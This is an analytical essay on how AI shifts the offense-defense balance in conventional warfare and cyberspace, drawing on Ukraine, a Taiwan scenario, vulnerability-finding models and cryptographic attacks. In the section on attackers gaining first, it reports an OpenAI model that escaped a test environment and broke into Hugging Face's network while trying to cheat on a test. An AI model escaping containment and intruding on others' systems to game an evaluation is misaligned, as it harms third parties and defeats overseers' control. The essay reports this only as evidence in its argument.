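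Commercial interest probably affects which claims officials hear most often, though it doesn't make those claims wrong. A company can sell both attack drones and interceptors by telling customers that today's defenses are too weak. It can promise that its own attack drones will get through and warn that the enemy's drones will too.

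## Whether AI helps the attacker in conventional war

Leaders may be wrong about how AI affects attackers, and so may the companies that promise their drones will get through defenses. Engineering studies, mathematical models and the war in Ukraine provide some evidence that AI makes it easier to destroy fixed targets but harder to move an army into enemy territory.

### The case for attack

An attacker has to find a target, choose a weapon and get it through, and AI could help with each step. Satellites, drones and radio receivers already collect more data than people can examine, and software can sort through it and mark what looks like a launcher or a command post. The political scientist Eliot Cohen writes in the introduction to Jones and Daniels's *War and the Modern Battlefield* (2025), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that AI let Israel carry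 out "orders of magnitude" more strikes on Hamas and Hezbollah than it otherwise could have. Neither group had air defenses like China's or America's, so the example shows how quickly AI can supply targets, but not whether the weapons would get through in a war between great powers.

The attacker also has to strike before the target moves. *How AI Would — and Wouldn't — Factor Into a U.S.-Chinese War* (Stephenson and Fedasiuk, 2022) describes American plans to combine data from every service's sensors in one network, where software would identify targets and recommend weapons. A missile truck that drives away ten minutes after firing is safe from an enemy who needs half an hour to respond, but not from one who needs five minutes. Saving time matters much less against a fixed target such as a runway. The plans were far from reality in 2022, when many operators struggled just to log in to their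 separate networks.

AI can also help an attacker destroy more targets with the same number of missiles. American forces expect to fire many missiles at Chinese ships and coastal defenses to be sure of destroying them. In an Air Force project called Golden Horde, missiles would communicate in flight, and if the first one destroyed the target, the others would look for another target. An attacker with 100 missiles who assigns four to each target can engage 25 targets. If two are usually enough and the others can switch, the same 100 missiles can destroy about 50. Stephenson and Fedasiuk thought missiles like these were at least a few years away.

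The boldest claims are about quantity. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and attack against defense in cyberspace. *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, ScienceBlog's summary of the report, describes a battle between 300 superb robotic fighters, able to kill nine enemy aircraft for every one lost, and 950 cheaper ones.

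The cheaper force wins under Lanchester's square law, an old model of attrition in which a force's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. The superb fighters score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap ones score 1 × 950², or 902,500. The model squares the number because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets.

To overcome a ninefold advantage in quality, a force therefore needs a little more than three times as many aircraft. AI could make that affordable. China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so 950 Valkyries would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. Robotic aircraft also need no pilot training, and an air force can store them for years, like missiles.

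But a defender can buy cheap aircraft too, and can use faster targeting against invading troops. The best reason to think AI might still help attackers more is that an attacker can concentrate its forces in one place, while a defender has to protect many places, including ports and bases that can't move.

### The case for defense

Hammes considers the same sensors and drones but concludes that they favor the defender, because invaders have to move. A defender can watch with satellites, drones and passive sensors, which receive signals without sending any. It can stay hidden until it fires, and its soldiers can operate remotely controlled weapons from far away. Hammes expects defenders to launch hundreds or even thousands of loitering munitions at each attacking brigade. These are drones that circle until they find something to hit.

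Invaders have traditionally overcome such risks by gathering a larger force at one point. Hammes thinks this works less well now that weapons have longer ranges, because defenders scattered over a wide area can all fire at that point. Invaders often can't scatter in the same way, because they may have to pass through a few chokepoints.

Hammes expects land-based missiles to beat ships. A launcher can hide in cluttered terrain and draw on large stocks of ammunition, while a ship has to cross open water with only what it can carry. This advantage shrinks with distance from shore, because fewer land-based missiles can reach the battle, and at some point attackers regain it.

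Air bases fit this argument less well. Even the F-35B, a fighter that can land vertically, needs large maintenance facilities that are easy to find, and an enemy could hit bases almost anywhere with missiles hidden in shipping containers. Hammes hopes that lasers and microwave weapons will protect the bases, partly because defenders can power them from the national grid, but in 2021 these weapons still had many problems.

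Hammes also argues that coordinating an attack by land, sea, air, space and cyber forces is about ten times harder than coordinating a defense. AI could weaken this argument, since software is good at fitting many movements to one timetable. But even with better coordination, the invader still has to cross the ground or the water.

### Hiding and finding

Both cases depend on which side can find the other. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue that a "hider-finder" competition between aircraft and air defenses has shaped air war since the 1960s. Each side tries to detect the other while limiting its own exposure to fire, and a side that does this badly suffers heavy losses.

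They tested whether drones have changed this by studying the fighting in western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. They found that air defenses, signal jamming and troop skill mattered a great deal. Drones also needed support from expensive equipment and highly trained people, so they didn't erase the advantages of stronger militaries.

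*Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (2022), by Calcara and three of the same colleagues, explains why radar can detect small, slow, low-flying drones more easily than many people assume. Small drones reflect less of a radar's signal, but the distance at which the radar detects an object is proportional to the fourth root of how strongly the object reflects that signal. A drone that reflects one-sixteenth as much as a fighter can therefore get only twice as close before the radar detects it. Radars usually filter out slow objects, but operators can change the filters. They can also spot low-flying drones by putting radars on masts, mountains or aircraft.

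The article examines how drones with a takeoff weight above 600 kilograms fare against modern air defenses. A Ukrainian air force pilot quoted in Lawfare gave Russia a 90 percent chance of shooting down one such drone, the American Gray Eagle. The article excludes the much smaller drones now widespread at the front in Ukraine, on the grounds that their short range and light payloads limit them to tactical effects at most. But thousands of tactical effects can add up, so the findings don't establish how small drones affect a ground war.

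Calcara and colleagues also criticize forecasts in which drones improve and air defenses stay the same. Advances in machine learning that could improve drones can also help defenders combine data from many kinds of sensors.

People trying to hide can use AI too. Burdette's team describes "fog of war machines," software that plans deception, an idea that appeared in War on the Rocks in 2019. The software could direct swarms of decoys, produce fake radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead, and occasionally reveal real units to add to the confusion. According to the 2019 article, software needs genuine examples to learn to spot fakes, and an enemy could spoil those examples by adding signs of fakery to its real signals.

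According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team argues that computing power alone can't defeat such deception, because combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem. No known method solves every large case of such a problem in a practical amount of time. But a missile crew rarely needs a perfect solution. It may only need to know which of six ships are carrying troops, and if it has enough missiles, it can fire at all six instead.

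Better hiding probably helps defenders more than attackers, since defenders have less need to move. Attackers gain from it mainly when they can conceal where they will strike.

### How numbers change the balance

Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies misled Germany about where they would come ashore, so German forces had to cover every plausible site. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses the landings to explain how the balance can change when both sides add forces. With many more troops on both sides, Germany could have defended all the likely sites better, while the Allies would have struggled to use their extra troops because Sword Beach was already congested. With far fewer, the Allies might have been unable to land enough troops to achieve anything.

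When two sides grow equally, the number of attackers who get through can rise and then fall to zero. Suppose a border has ten gaps, and it takes one guard to close each. The attackers can see which gaps are open, and any number of them can use the same gap. With five guards and five attackers, five gaps stay open and all five attackers get through. With nine on each side, one gap stays open and all nine attackers use it. With ten on each side, the guards close every gap and no one gets through.

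Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion is less abrupt. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly along the front. The attacker packs as many troops as it can into a few points. One unit of troops is the most that can usefully fit at a point, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. With ten points and equal forces, the model gives these results:

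| Units on each side | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Units of defenders at each point** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Units of attackers that break through** | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

With two units on each side, for example, the attacker sends one unit to each of two points. It loses 0.4 of a unit at each and gets 0.6 through, for a total of 1.2. The share of attackers who get through falls from the start, from 80 percent to 60 percent, and keeps falling as both forces grow. Larger numbers still help the attacker at first because the total that gets through rises, and an invader needs a force of some size to accomplish anything once inside.

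This pattern, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling, appears when defenders can hold any point they fully cover and can eventually cover every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defenses can ever cover every point. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting. Then 9 percent of the missiles get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If every missile that gets past hits the ship, an attack with 10 missiles lands about one hit and an attack with 100 lands nine, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. The ship can't solve the problem by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

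AI could help the attacker by making missiles cheaper to build in large numbers, but it could also help the defender by making interceptors more accurate. If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, and AI raises each interceptor's chance of hitting to 90 percent, only one missile in 100 gets through.

Defensive drones might be able to cover every approach, since they can hover, coordinate closely and destroy several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. If drones can do this, swarms will favor attackers at first and defenders once the swarms are large enough. The model assumes that both sides' swarms grow together, so this result may not hold for a defender whose swarm grows more slowly than the attacker's.

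### The ground war in Ukraine

Ukraine had a few hundred drones when Russia invaded in 2022 and was making millions a year by 2025, according to Cohen, and Russia also increased its production. The drones made it hard to move vehicles. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* quotes a New York Times report of soldiers hiking for miles, ducking into cover, because drones make the ground too dangerous for jeeps, armored carriers and tanks. If larger numbers of drones had mainly helped attackers, armies should have found it easier to break through.

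Attackers on foot may still slip past a few positions, but they will struggle to bring up enough troops and supplies to exploit a gap. Drones also attack defenders, who have to bring up food, ammunition and replacements, but soldiers holding a position can stay under cover longer than soldiers trying to take it. The fighting on the ground therefore mostly supports Hammes.

It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. In early 2024, CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* found that people still piloted most of the drones and that the drones were not broadly networked. It concluded that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because both were innovating so fast. So the war is better evidence about large numbers of cheap sensors and weapons than about AI. More autonomy would probably strengthen the effect, since a drone that can steer itself is harder to stop by jamming its pilot's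 signal. Mines and artillery have also slowed attacks, and their effects are hard to separate from those of drones.

Away from the front, attackers have done better. Ukraine's uncrewed boats and submersibles halted Russia's Black Sea Fleet, which has suffered losses of more than 30 percent. These attacks also served a defensive purpose, because they kept the fleet away from Ukraine's coast. The June 2025 strike on Russian bombers showed that aircraft parked far behind the front are vulnerable too.

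### An invasion of Taiwan

In a war over Taiwan, both sides would attack some targets and defend others. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) identifies ways drones could carry out key missions for China, Taiwan and the United States.

| Stage | Attacker | How AI could help the attacker | How AI could help the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strikes on bases and networks** | China | Missiles that adapt in flight, drones that jam radar | More accurate interceptors, better decoys |
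| **Crossing the strait** | China | Decoy ships, better coordination | Finding and hitting the transports |
| **American forces approaching Taiwan** | United States | Finding Chinese launchers, wasting fewer missiles | Finding American ships, laying mines with uncrewed submarines |

Stephenson and Fedasiuk expect China to attack American sensors and communications soon after a war begins. In 2020 the PLA awarded contracts for swarms of drones with radar jammers, which could fly near American carriers or bases in Japan. China also has hundreds of ballistic missiles for striking carriers and aircraft, including aircraft at bases as far away as Guam. It doesn't need AI to find those bases, but AI could help its missiles get past their defenses. An executive at a Chinese missile company said in 2016 that its next cruise missiles would use AI to adjust their flight paths.

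Suppose China needs to land 60 shiploads of troops in Taiwan. If Taiwan's missiles sink 20 percent of the transports, China has to send 75. If AI helps the missiles sink 60 percent, China has to send 150, and it faces similar losses every time it sends supplies. But if China's opening strikes have destroyed half of Taiwan's launchers and losses fall to 30 percent, 86 transports are enough. The help AI gives China in the opening strikes could therefore undo much of the help it gives Taiwan against the landing, unless Taiwan hides and disperses its launchers well enough for them to survive.

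Taiwan may also benefit from scaling. A large force can land on an island in only a limited number of places, so defenders need fewer weapons to cover them all than they would to cover a long land border. An invader could still trick them into guarding the wrong beaches, as the Allies did before the Normandy landings.

American ships coming to help would face the same dangers as the Chinese transports. Hammes writes that the United States and its allies only have to defend, while China has to seize territory, and he recommends filling the first island chain with cheap missiles, drones and mines. This works best if the weapons are in place before the war. Reinforcements would have to cross the Pacific and come within range of launchers hidden on the Chinese mainland. Large uncrewed submarines could also mine the Taiwan and Luzon Straits.

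Some of the AI that would help the United States most is for maintenance and logistics. The Pentagon wants software to predict when aircraft parts will fail and when supplies need to move, which matters more to a force fighting halfway around the world than to one near its own ports. Stephenson and Fedasiuk judged in 2022 that AI probably wouldn't decide the outcome of a war between the United States and China. AI has improved a great deal since then, but China would still have to move its forces across the strait, and the United States would still have to move its own across the Pacific.

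If each side could keep the other's ships away from Taiwan, China would struggle to land an army and the United States would struggle to deliver help. This stalemate would help Taiwan as long as it had enough food, fuel and ammunition. It would help China more if China blockaded the island instead of invading.

### Three kinds of operation

When both sides have AI, it probably helps a defender hold territory more than it helps an attacker seize it. The war in Ukraine and Hammes's argument about movement both support this view, though the war is better evidence about drones than about AI. The defender needs enough weapons to cover the places where an attack might come, and those weapons have to survive the opening strikes. Azerbaijan's victory in 2020 suggests that defenders with outdated weapons and training are vulnerable.

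AI probably helps attackers destroy fixed targets. Runways can't be hidden, and missile attacks become more effective as attacker and defender both add weapons, unless interceptors improve a great deal. Iran's strikes on American bases in 2026 fit this pattern, although they depended more on cheap weapons than on AI.

AI probably helps whoever is trying to keep others out of an area, especially close to shore. Ukraine kept the Black Sea Fleet away from its coast, and Taiwan could do this to a Chinese landing force. China could use the same methods to keep American ships away, in which case AI would make the Chinese coast easier to defend and Taiwan harder to rescue.

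## Whether AI helps the attacker in cyberspace

In a war over Taiwan, China and the United States would attack each other's computer networks as well as ships and bases. Many officials thought attackers had the advantage in cyberspace long before AI could write software. AI is now very good at finding software flaws. Whether that helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on how fast defenders fix them.

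### The belief that attack wins online

In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Smythe writes that American military leaders and policymakers increasingly agree that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. Smythe disagrees. The essay's title echoes Van Evera's work on the armies of 1914.

The usual argument for the belief is that a defender has to protect every program, account and device, while an attacker needs only one way in. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. For example, attackers choose the target, the time and the goal, and they don't have to keep anyone's services running. But defenders design their own networks, can watch what happens inside them, and can recover from an attack. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and doubts that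 one answer holds for all of cyberspace.

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that people infer the attacker's advantage from how common break-ins are, not from measurement. Slayton compares what each side gains from an operation with what it spends. Large systems have more flaws than a defender can find, but well-run organizations check software before using it, scan for problems and install updates. Slayton attributes most defensive failures to poor management and most successful attacks to the attackers' simpler goals.

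Cyberattacks are much harder when they have to damage machinery. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. Most of the money went to intelligence, because the attackers had to learn how engineers ran the centrifuges, and much of that knowledge wasn't on any computer. The defender had the advantage on cost, but both sides valued the nuclear program far more than the operation cost them, so a determined government might still consider such an attack worthwhile.

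In *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015), the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued that people mistake the ease of deceiving others online for the ease of attacking them. An attacker inside a complex network must be cautious to avoid discovery, and the defender can set traps, such as fake files that reveal anyone who opens them.

These scholars think skill and organization matter more than technology. AI complicates this because it can supply some of the skill. Slayton found that both sides spend most of their money on skilled workers, so a technology that does part of those workers' jobs could greatly change the balance. Attackers wouldn't necessarily gain more, since many defenders are short of skilled workers too.

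### A model of finding and fixing

Slayton describes attackers and defenders racing to find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has the same probability, *p*, of finding any one of them. The attacker can use any flaw that it has found and the defender hasn't fixed.

If the defender immediately fixes everything it finds, the attacker can use 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws. When *p* is 0.1, the attacker finds 10 flaws and can use 9, because the defender has fixed one. When *p* is 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and can use 25. When *p* is 0.9, the attacker finds 90 but can use only 9. Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. Larger forces have a similar effect in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion.

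The result changes if repairs are slow. If the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds before the attacker can act, the number of usable flaws is 100*p*(1 − 0.5*p*), which keeps rising as *p* increases.

| Probability of finding a flaw | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds** | 9 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| **If it fixes 80 percent** | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 | 20 |
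| **If it fixes half** | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 50 |

If the defender fixes a share *r* of the flaws it finds, the number of usable flaws peaks when *p* is 1/(2*r*). If it fixes 80 percent, the peak is at *p* = 0.625. If it fixes half or less, the number never falls as the tools improve, so in this model better tools can end up helping the defender only if it fixes in time more than half of the flaws it finds.

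In the model, the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI, they will instead find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. If both sides found the same 50 flaws and the defender fixed half, 25 would remain usable instead of 37.5. The model also leaves out flaws in new software. A determined attacker may need only a few flaws, though it will probably have to search longer to find them.

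### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Anthropic tested how well nine of its models could find 21 known bugs from the programs' source code alone. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models may have remembered some of the older bugs from their training data. On the nine bugs that no model recognized, the three models found zero, one and five, which is a large increase, though in a small test.

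The same experiments suggest an advantage for defenders. An earlier model, Mythos 5, found 20 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code when researchers told it which rule the program was supposed to follow, and 11 when they didn't. A company that wrote a program probably knows the rules better than an outsider does. If a defender finds flaws at the higher rate and an attacker at the lower one, the attacker is left with only 2 or 3 usable flaws in 100 when the defender immediately fixes everything it finds, and 27 when it fixes half.

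Repairs have often been slower than that. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports early results from a program in which about 50 organizations used Mythos Preview to search their software. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75, or about 14 percent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

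The 14 percent is a snapshot taken when many of the reports were recent, and it may miss repairs that went unannounced. Companies fixing their own code were faster. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic sells these tools, so it has an interest in impressive numbers, but outside security firms did most of the reviews of the open-source findings. Of the 1,752 findings reviewed, 91 percent were real flaws and 62 percent were serious.

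A repair also protects only the people who install it. Attackers can keep using a flaw against a hospital or power company that hasn't installed the repair, even if the developer released it months ago.

### Why AI might stop helping defenders

Until recently, AI probably helped defenders more than attackers. Withers (2025) reached that conclusion in the CNAS report *Tipping the Scales* because software can monitor an entire network continuously and respond to an attack immediately. Defenders can also share what they learn, while attackers have to work in secret. But Withers also describes three ways the advantage could shift to attackers, and spends more time on them because a shift would be dangerous, not because the evidence for it is stronger.

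The most capable AI could become too expensive to use everywhere. An organization with 1,000 programs would have to pay for a thorough search of every one, while an attacker could choose 20 and pay to search only those. This difference hardly mattered with older security tools, which cost almost nothing to run. Withers notes that the price of any given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year, but the newest models remain expensive. Defenders can share the cost when they use the same software. Mozilla can search Firefox once for all its users, but a government with custom software has to pay for its own search.

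AI's mistakes could also hurt defenders more than attackers. A defensive system that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network harms the people it should protect, while an attacker who doesn't care about collateral damage can accept more errors.

Finally, AI could carry out a whole attack without human help. In September 2025 Withers thought AI's practical effects on hacking were still mostly incremental. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations of multistep attacks. Simulated networks may be easier to attack than well-defended real ones, but a fully automated attack is now much less hypothetical than when Withers wrote.

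### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a new US standard. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or update came from its claimed sender. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who wasn't a specialist in this kind of cryptography, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

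The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Larger versions were still impractical to break. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery exposed no one. It helped defenders because the US government learned of the weakness before it could adopt the scheme.

Some discoveries are hard to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that anyone can verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. But Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and that result was much harder to confirm. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. If this is typical, experts will struggle to keep up with AI's discoveries in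 cryptography, as software maintainers already do with bugs.

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and are keeping the methods secret. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the government adopted to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

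HAWK had no users, but these weaknesses are in cryptography that people already rely on, so fixing them means replacing that cryptography across a very large number of systems. The NSA had already set a timetable for the most sensitive government systems. It required new purchases to meet the new standards from 2027 and agencies to retire, by 2030, older systems that don't meet them, according to InfoCom's *Η NSA ζητεί άμεση επιτάχυνση της μετάβασης στη μετακβαντική κρυπτογραφία* (2026). On December 2 the NSA urged agencies to move faster. If they kept to the old dates, some government systems could remain exposed for about three years after the companies had protected their own.

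New cryptography protects future messages but not secrets that spies have already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies answered in their statement that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is probably true of a rival with comparable AI. Stopping the research might delay a rival that would otherwise steal the results, but it would also delay the warning to defenders. Green had argued in July that this is an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the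 world is already replacing its old ones (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Proving that software is safe

Defenders could also use AI for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program lacks certain kinds of flaws. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the ready-made code that programmers build into their own software.

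Claude turned existing tests into precise mathematical statements and wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine. The proofs show that 239 library entry points, where other programs call the code, won't cause a crash under stated conditions. A separate program checked each proof, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. Claude also found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, fixed some of them, and wrote proofs for the corrected code.

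In the model, verification reduces the number of flaws both sides search for. If proofs removed 60 of the 100 flaws, every figure in the table would fall by 60 percent. Even with perfect tools and only half the known flaws repaired in time, the attacker would have 20 usable flaws instead of 50.

The proofs cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions that someone wrote down. So far, they apply to simple programs for one type of chip in a simulated operating system. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that software is messier than mathematics, because someone has to define how a program should behave before AI can prove that it does. A program can do what its designers specified and still let an attacker in if the designers failed to anticipate how people would use it.

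### Will attackers gain first and defenders later?

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August 2026 that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the companies also wrote that AI was already helping to repair old weaknesses, and that quick action during a "defenders' window" could make computers much safer. Several of the companies sell the defenses they recommend.

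Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at Georgia Tech, predicts in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that attackers will gain first because many defenders adopt AI slowly. Rules that reward paperwork over security delay defenders' adoption, and small companies struggle even with today's threats. Once most defenders have AI, he expects them to gain more than attackers, because AI is good at detecting intruders and poor at the creativity and deception that difficult attacks require. He therefore expects AI to help least with governments' most advanced operations.

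His main example is an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face's own AI agents detected it almost instantly. But it was trying to cheat on a test, and a government's spies would probably tell their model to be much stealthier. When the defenders asked American AI models to analyze the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the defenders used Chinese models instead.

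The claim that AI lacks creativity now looks weak, since Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK that expert reviewers had missed. The claim about deception is stronger, because finding a flaw is different from staying hidden in a victim's network for months. But governments already seem to find AI useful. SC Media reports that suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool in 2025 to target about 30 organizations.

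The first half of the prediction, that attackers will gain at first, fits the evidence on finding and fixing flaws. The second half depends on defenders repairing most flaws in time and on the flaws starting to run out, and both are uncertain. Withers doubts that the flaws will run out, because complex software may contain a practically inexhaustible number. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with an older model two Firefox versions earlier, so the older model had evidently missed many. If each new model keeps finding flaws that the last one missed, both sides could find far more than they do now without coming close to finding them all.

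Large companies that update their software quickly will probably be the first to benefit from better defense. Organizations that can't make repairs may benefit much later, or never.

### Military networks and old equipment

Armed forces have many systems that are slow to patch. A browser maker can send an update to millions of people overnight, but a military may have to test a software fix on a ship or a missile, wait until the equipment is out of service, and send someone to install it.

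MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that agencies may have to replace hardware in systems that handle classified information, military command or weapons. The NSA warns that the built-in code and chips these devices use to check which software to trust may be impossible to update after purchase. It also tells agencies to isolate and monitor anything they can't fix immediately.

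Before the Pentagon can move to post-quantum cryptography, it has to find out what cryptography it already uses. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Orders Rapid Shift to Post-Quantum Crypto*, a November 2025 memo ordered every part of the department to list the cryptography in its systems, including weapons programs, drones and industrial equipment. China's armed forces probably face similar difficulties, since PLA specialists have doubts about whether the PLA can secure its networks.

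Military systems have some protection that commercial software lacks. Many are on closed networks, and an enemy can't download a warship's code and search it. Suppose an attacker and the maker of a commercial program each find 90 percent of its flaws, and the maker fixes 90 percent of the ones it finds before they can be used. The attacker could then use about 17 of every 100 flaws. For an old military radio, suppose the owner also finds 90 percent but fixes only 20 percent of those in time, while the attacker finds only 20 percent because it has little access to the software. The attacker could then use about 16 of every 100 flaws, so the radio is about as safe as the commercial program.

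But the radio's safety depends on the attacker knowing few of its flaws. If better AI or a stolen copy of the code lets the attacker find 60 percent of them, the attacker can use about 49. An attacker who found every flaw in the commercial program could use only 19. AI is therefore likely to help attackers most against old equipment protected mainly by secrecy.

Militaries also depend on civilian ports, power companies and telephone networks, which are easier to reach. American intelligence agencies have found Chinese hackers in some of this infrastructure, apparently preparing to disrupt it in a crisis or war.

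But a cyberattack helps in a war only if it works when commanders need it. Withers thinks the difficulty of timing is one reason Russia's cyberattacks played a modest role in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Advanced operations took months and thousands of hours of work to prepare, and planners couldn't know so far ahead which targets would matter. If AI shortened the work to days, it would remove much of that problem and make cyberattacks more useful for supporting an invasion or an opening strike. AI would help less against machinery that only the engineers who run it understand, as with the centrifuges in Iran.

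## Whether belief in easy attack makes war likelier

Leaders will act on what they believe about how AI affects attack and defense, even if they are wrong. People who warn that a belief in easy attack is dangerous are claiming that leaders hold the belief, that it changes their plans, and that the new plans make war likelier. Any of these claims could be false. Leaders might believe attack is easy but still plan for defense, or their plans might frighten a rival into caution. Most of the evidence for all three claims together comes from Europe in 1914.

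### The cult of the offensive

Van Evera (1984) argued in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* that Europeans' mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage was a principal cause of the war. Machine guns, barbed wire, faster-firing rifles and railroads had given defenders a large advantage. The American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown this, but Europeans largely overlooked it, so few foresaw years of trench warfare. Some British and French officers thought that high morale could overcome machine guns, and that attacking would itself raise morale.

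Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, used arithmetic to argue that faster-firing guns helped attackers. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute, they fire 10,000 more. But in both cases the attackers fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders, and men in a trench are much harder to hit than men crossing open ground.

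In *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, Snyder (1984) argued that the armies' offensive plans made every state fear invasion. Snyder's book *The Ideology of the Offensive* explains the French, German and Russian plans separately, tracing the French plan, for example, to the army's defense of itself as an institution and the Russian plan partly to bureaucratic politics. Snyder thought the officers' belief in attack was partly a result of their plans, which makes it harder to treat the belief as the cause of those plans. The belief could still have done harm by discouraging anyone from questioning them.

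### From plans to war

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Under the Schlieffen Plan, it would defeat France quickly by attacking through Belgium, then turn on Russia, which needed longer to assemble its army. The Germans had to seize Liège, a Belgian rail junction, before the Belgians could strengthen its defenses or destroy the bridges and tunnels, so their troops had to cross the border as soon as Germany mobilized. Germany had no plan for mobilizing and then waiting while diplomats talked. It invaded Luxembourg on August 1, 1914, the day it ordered full mobilization.

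Russia's plans were inflexible in another way. After Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, Russian leaders wanted to mobilize against Austria alone. Their generals told them no such plan existed and that improvising one would disrupt the railroads, leaving Russia unable to mobilize properly against Germany. On July 30 the government chose full mobilization. Van Evera infers that the officers had never prepared for a partial mobilization because they thought it was dangerous. They expected Germany to join the war, and they believed whoever mobilized first would have the advantage.

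Joseph Joffre, the French commander, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. A short delay could lose that much ground only if a small advantage in numbers let an army advance a long way. Van Evera later illustrated this with an example in which a surprise move turns an attacker's 2-to-1 disadvantage into a 2-to-1 advantage. The move achieves little if attackers need 3 to 1 to win, but it is decisive if they need only 1.5 to 1.

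The belief that attacking was easy also made German leaders more afraid of the future. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent in four years and was building railroads toward the German border. The German foreign secretary later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, had urged him in May 1914 to provoke a war soon, because in two or three years Germany's enemies would be too strong. If Moltke had thought defense was easy, a larger Russian army would have worried him less.

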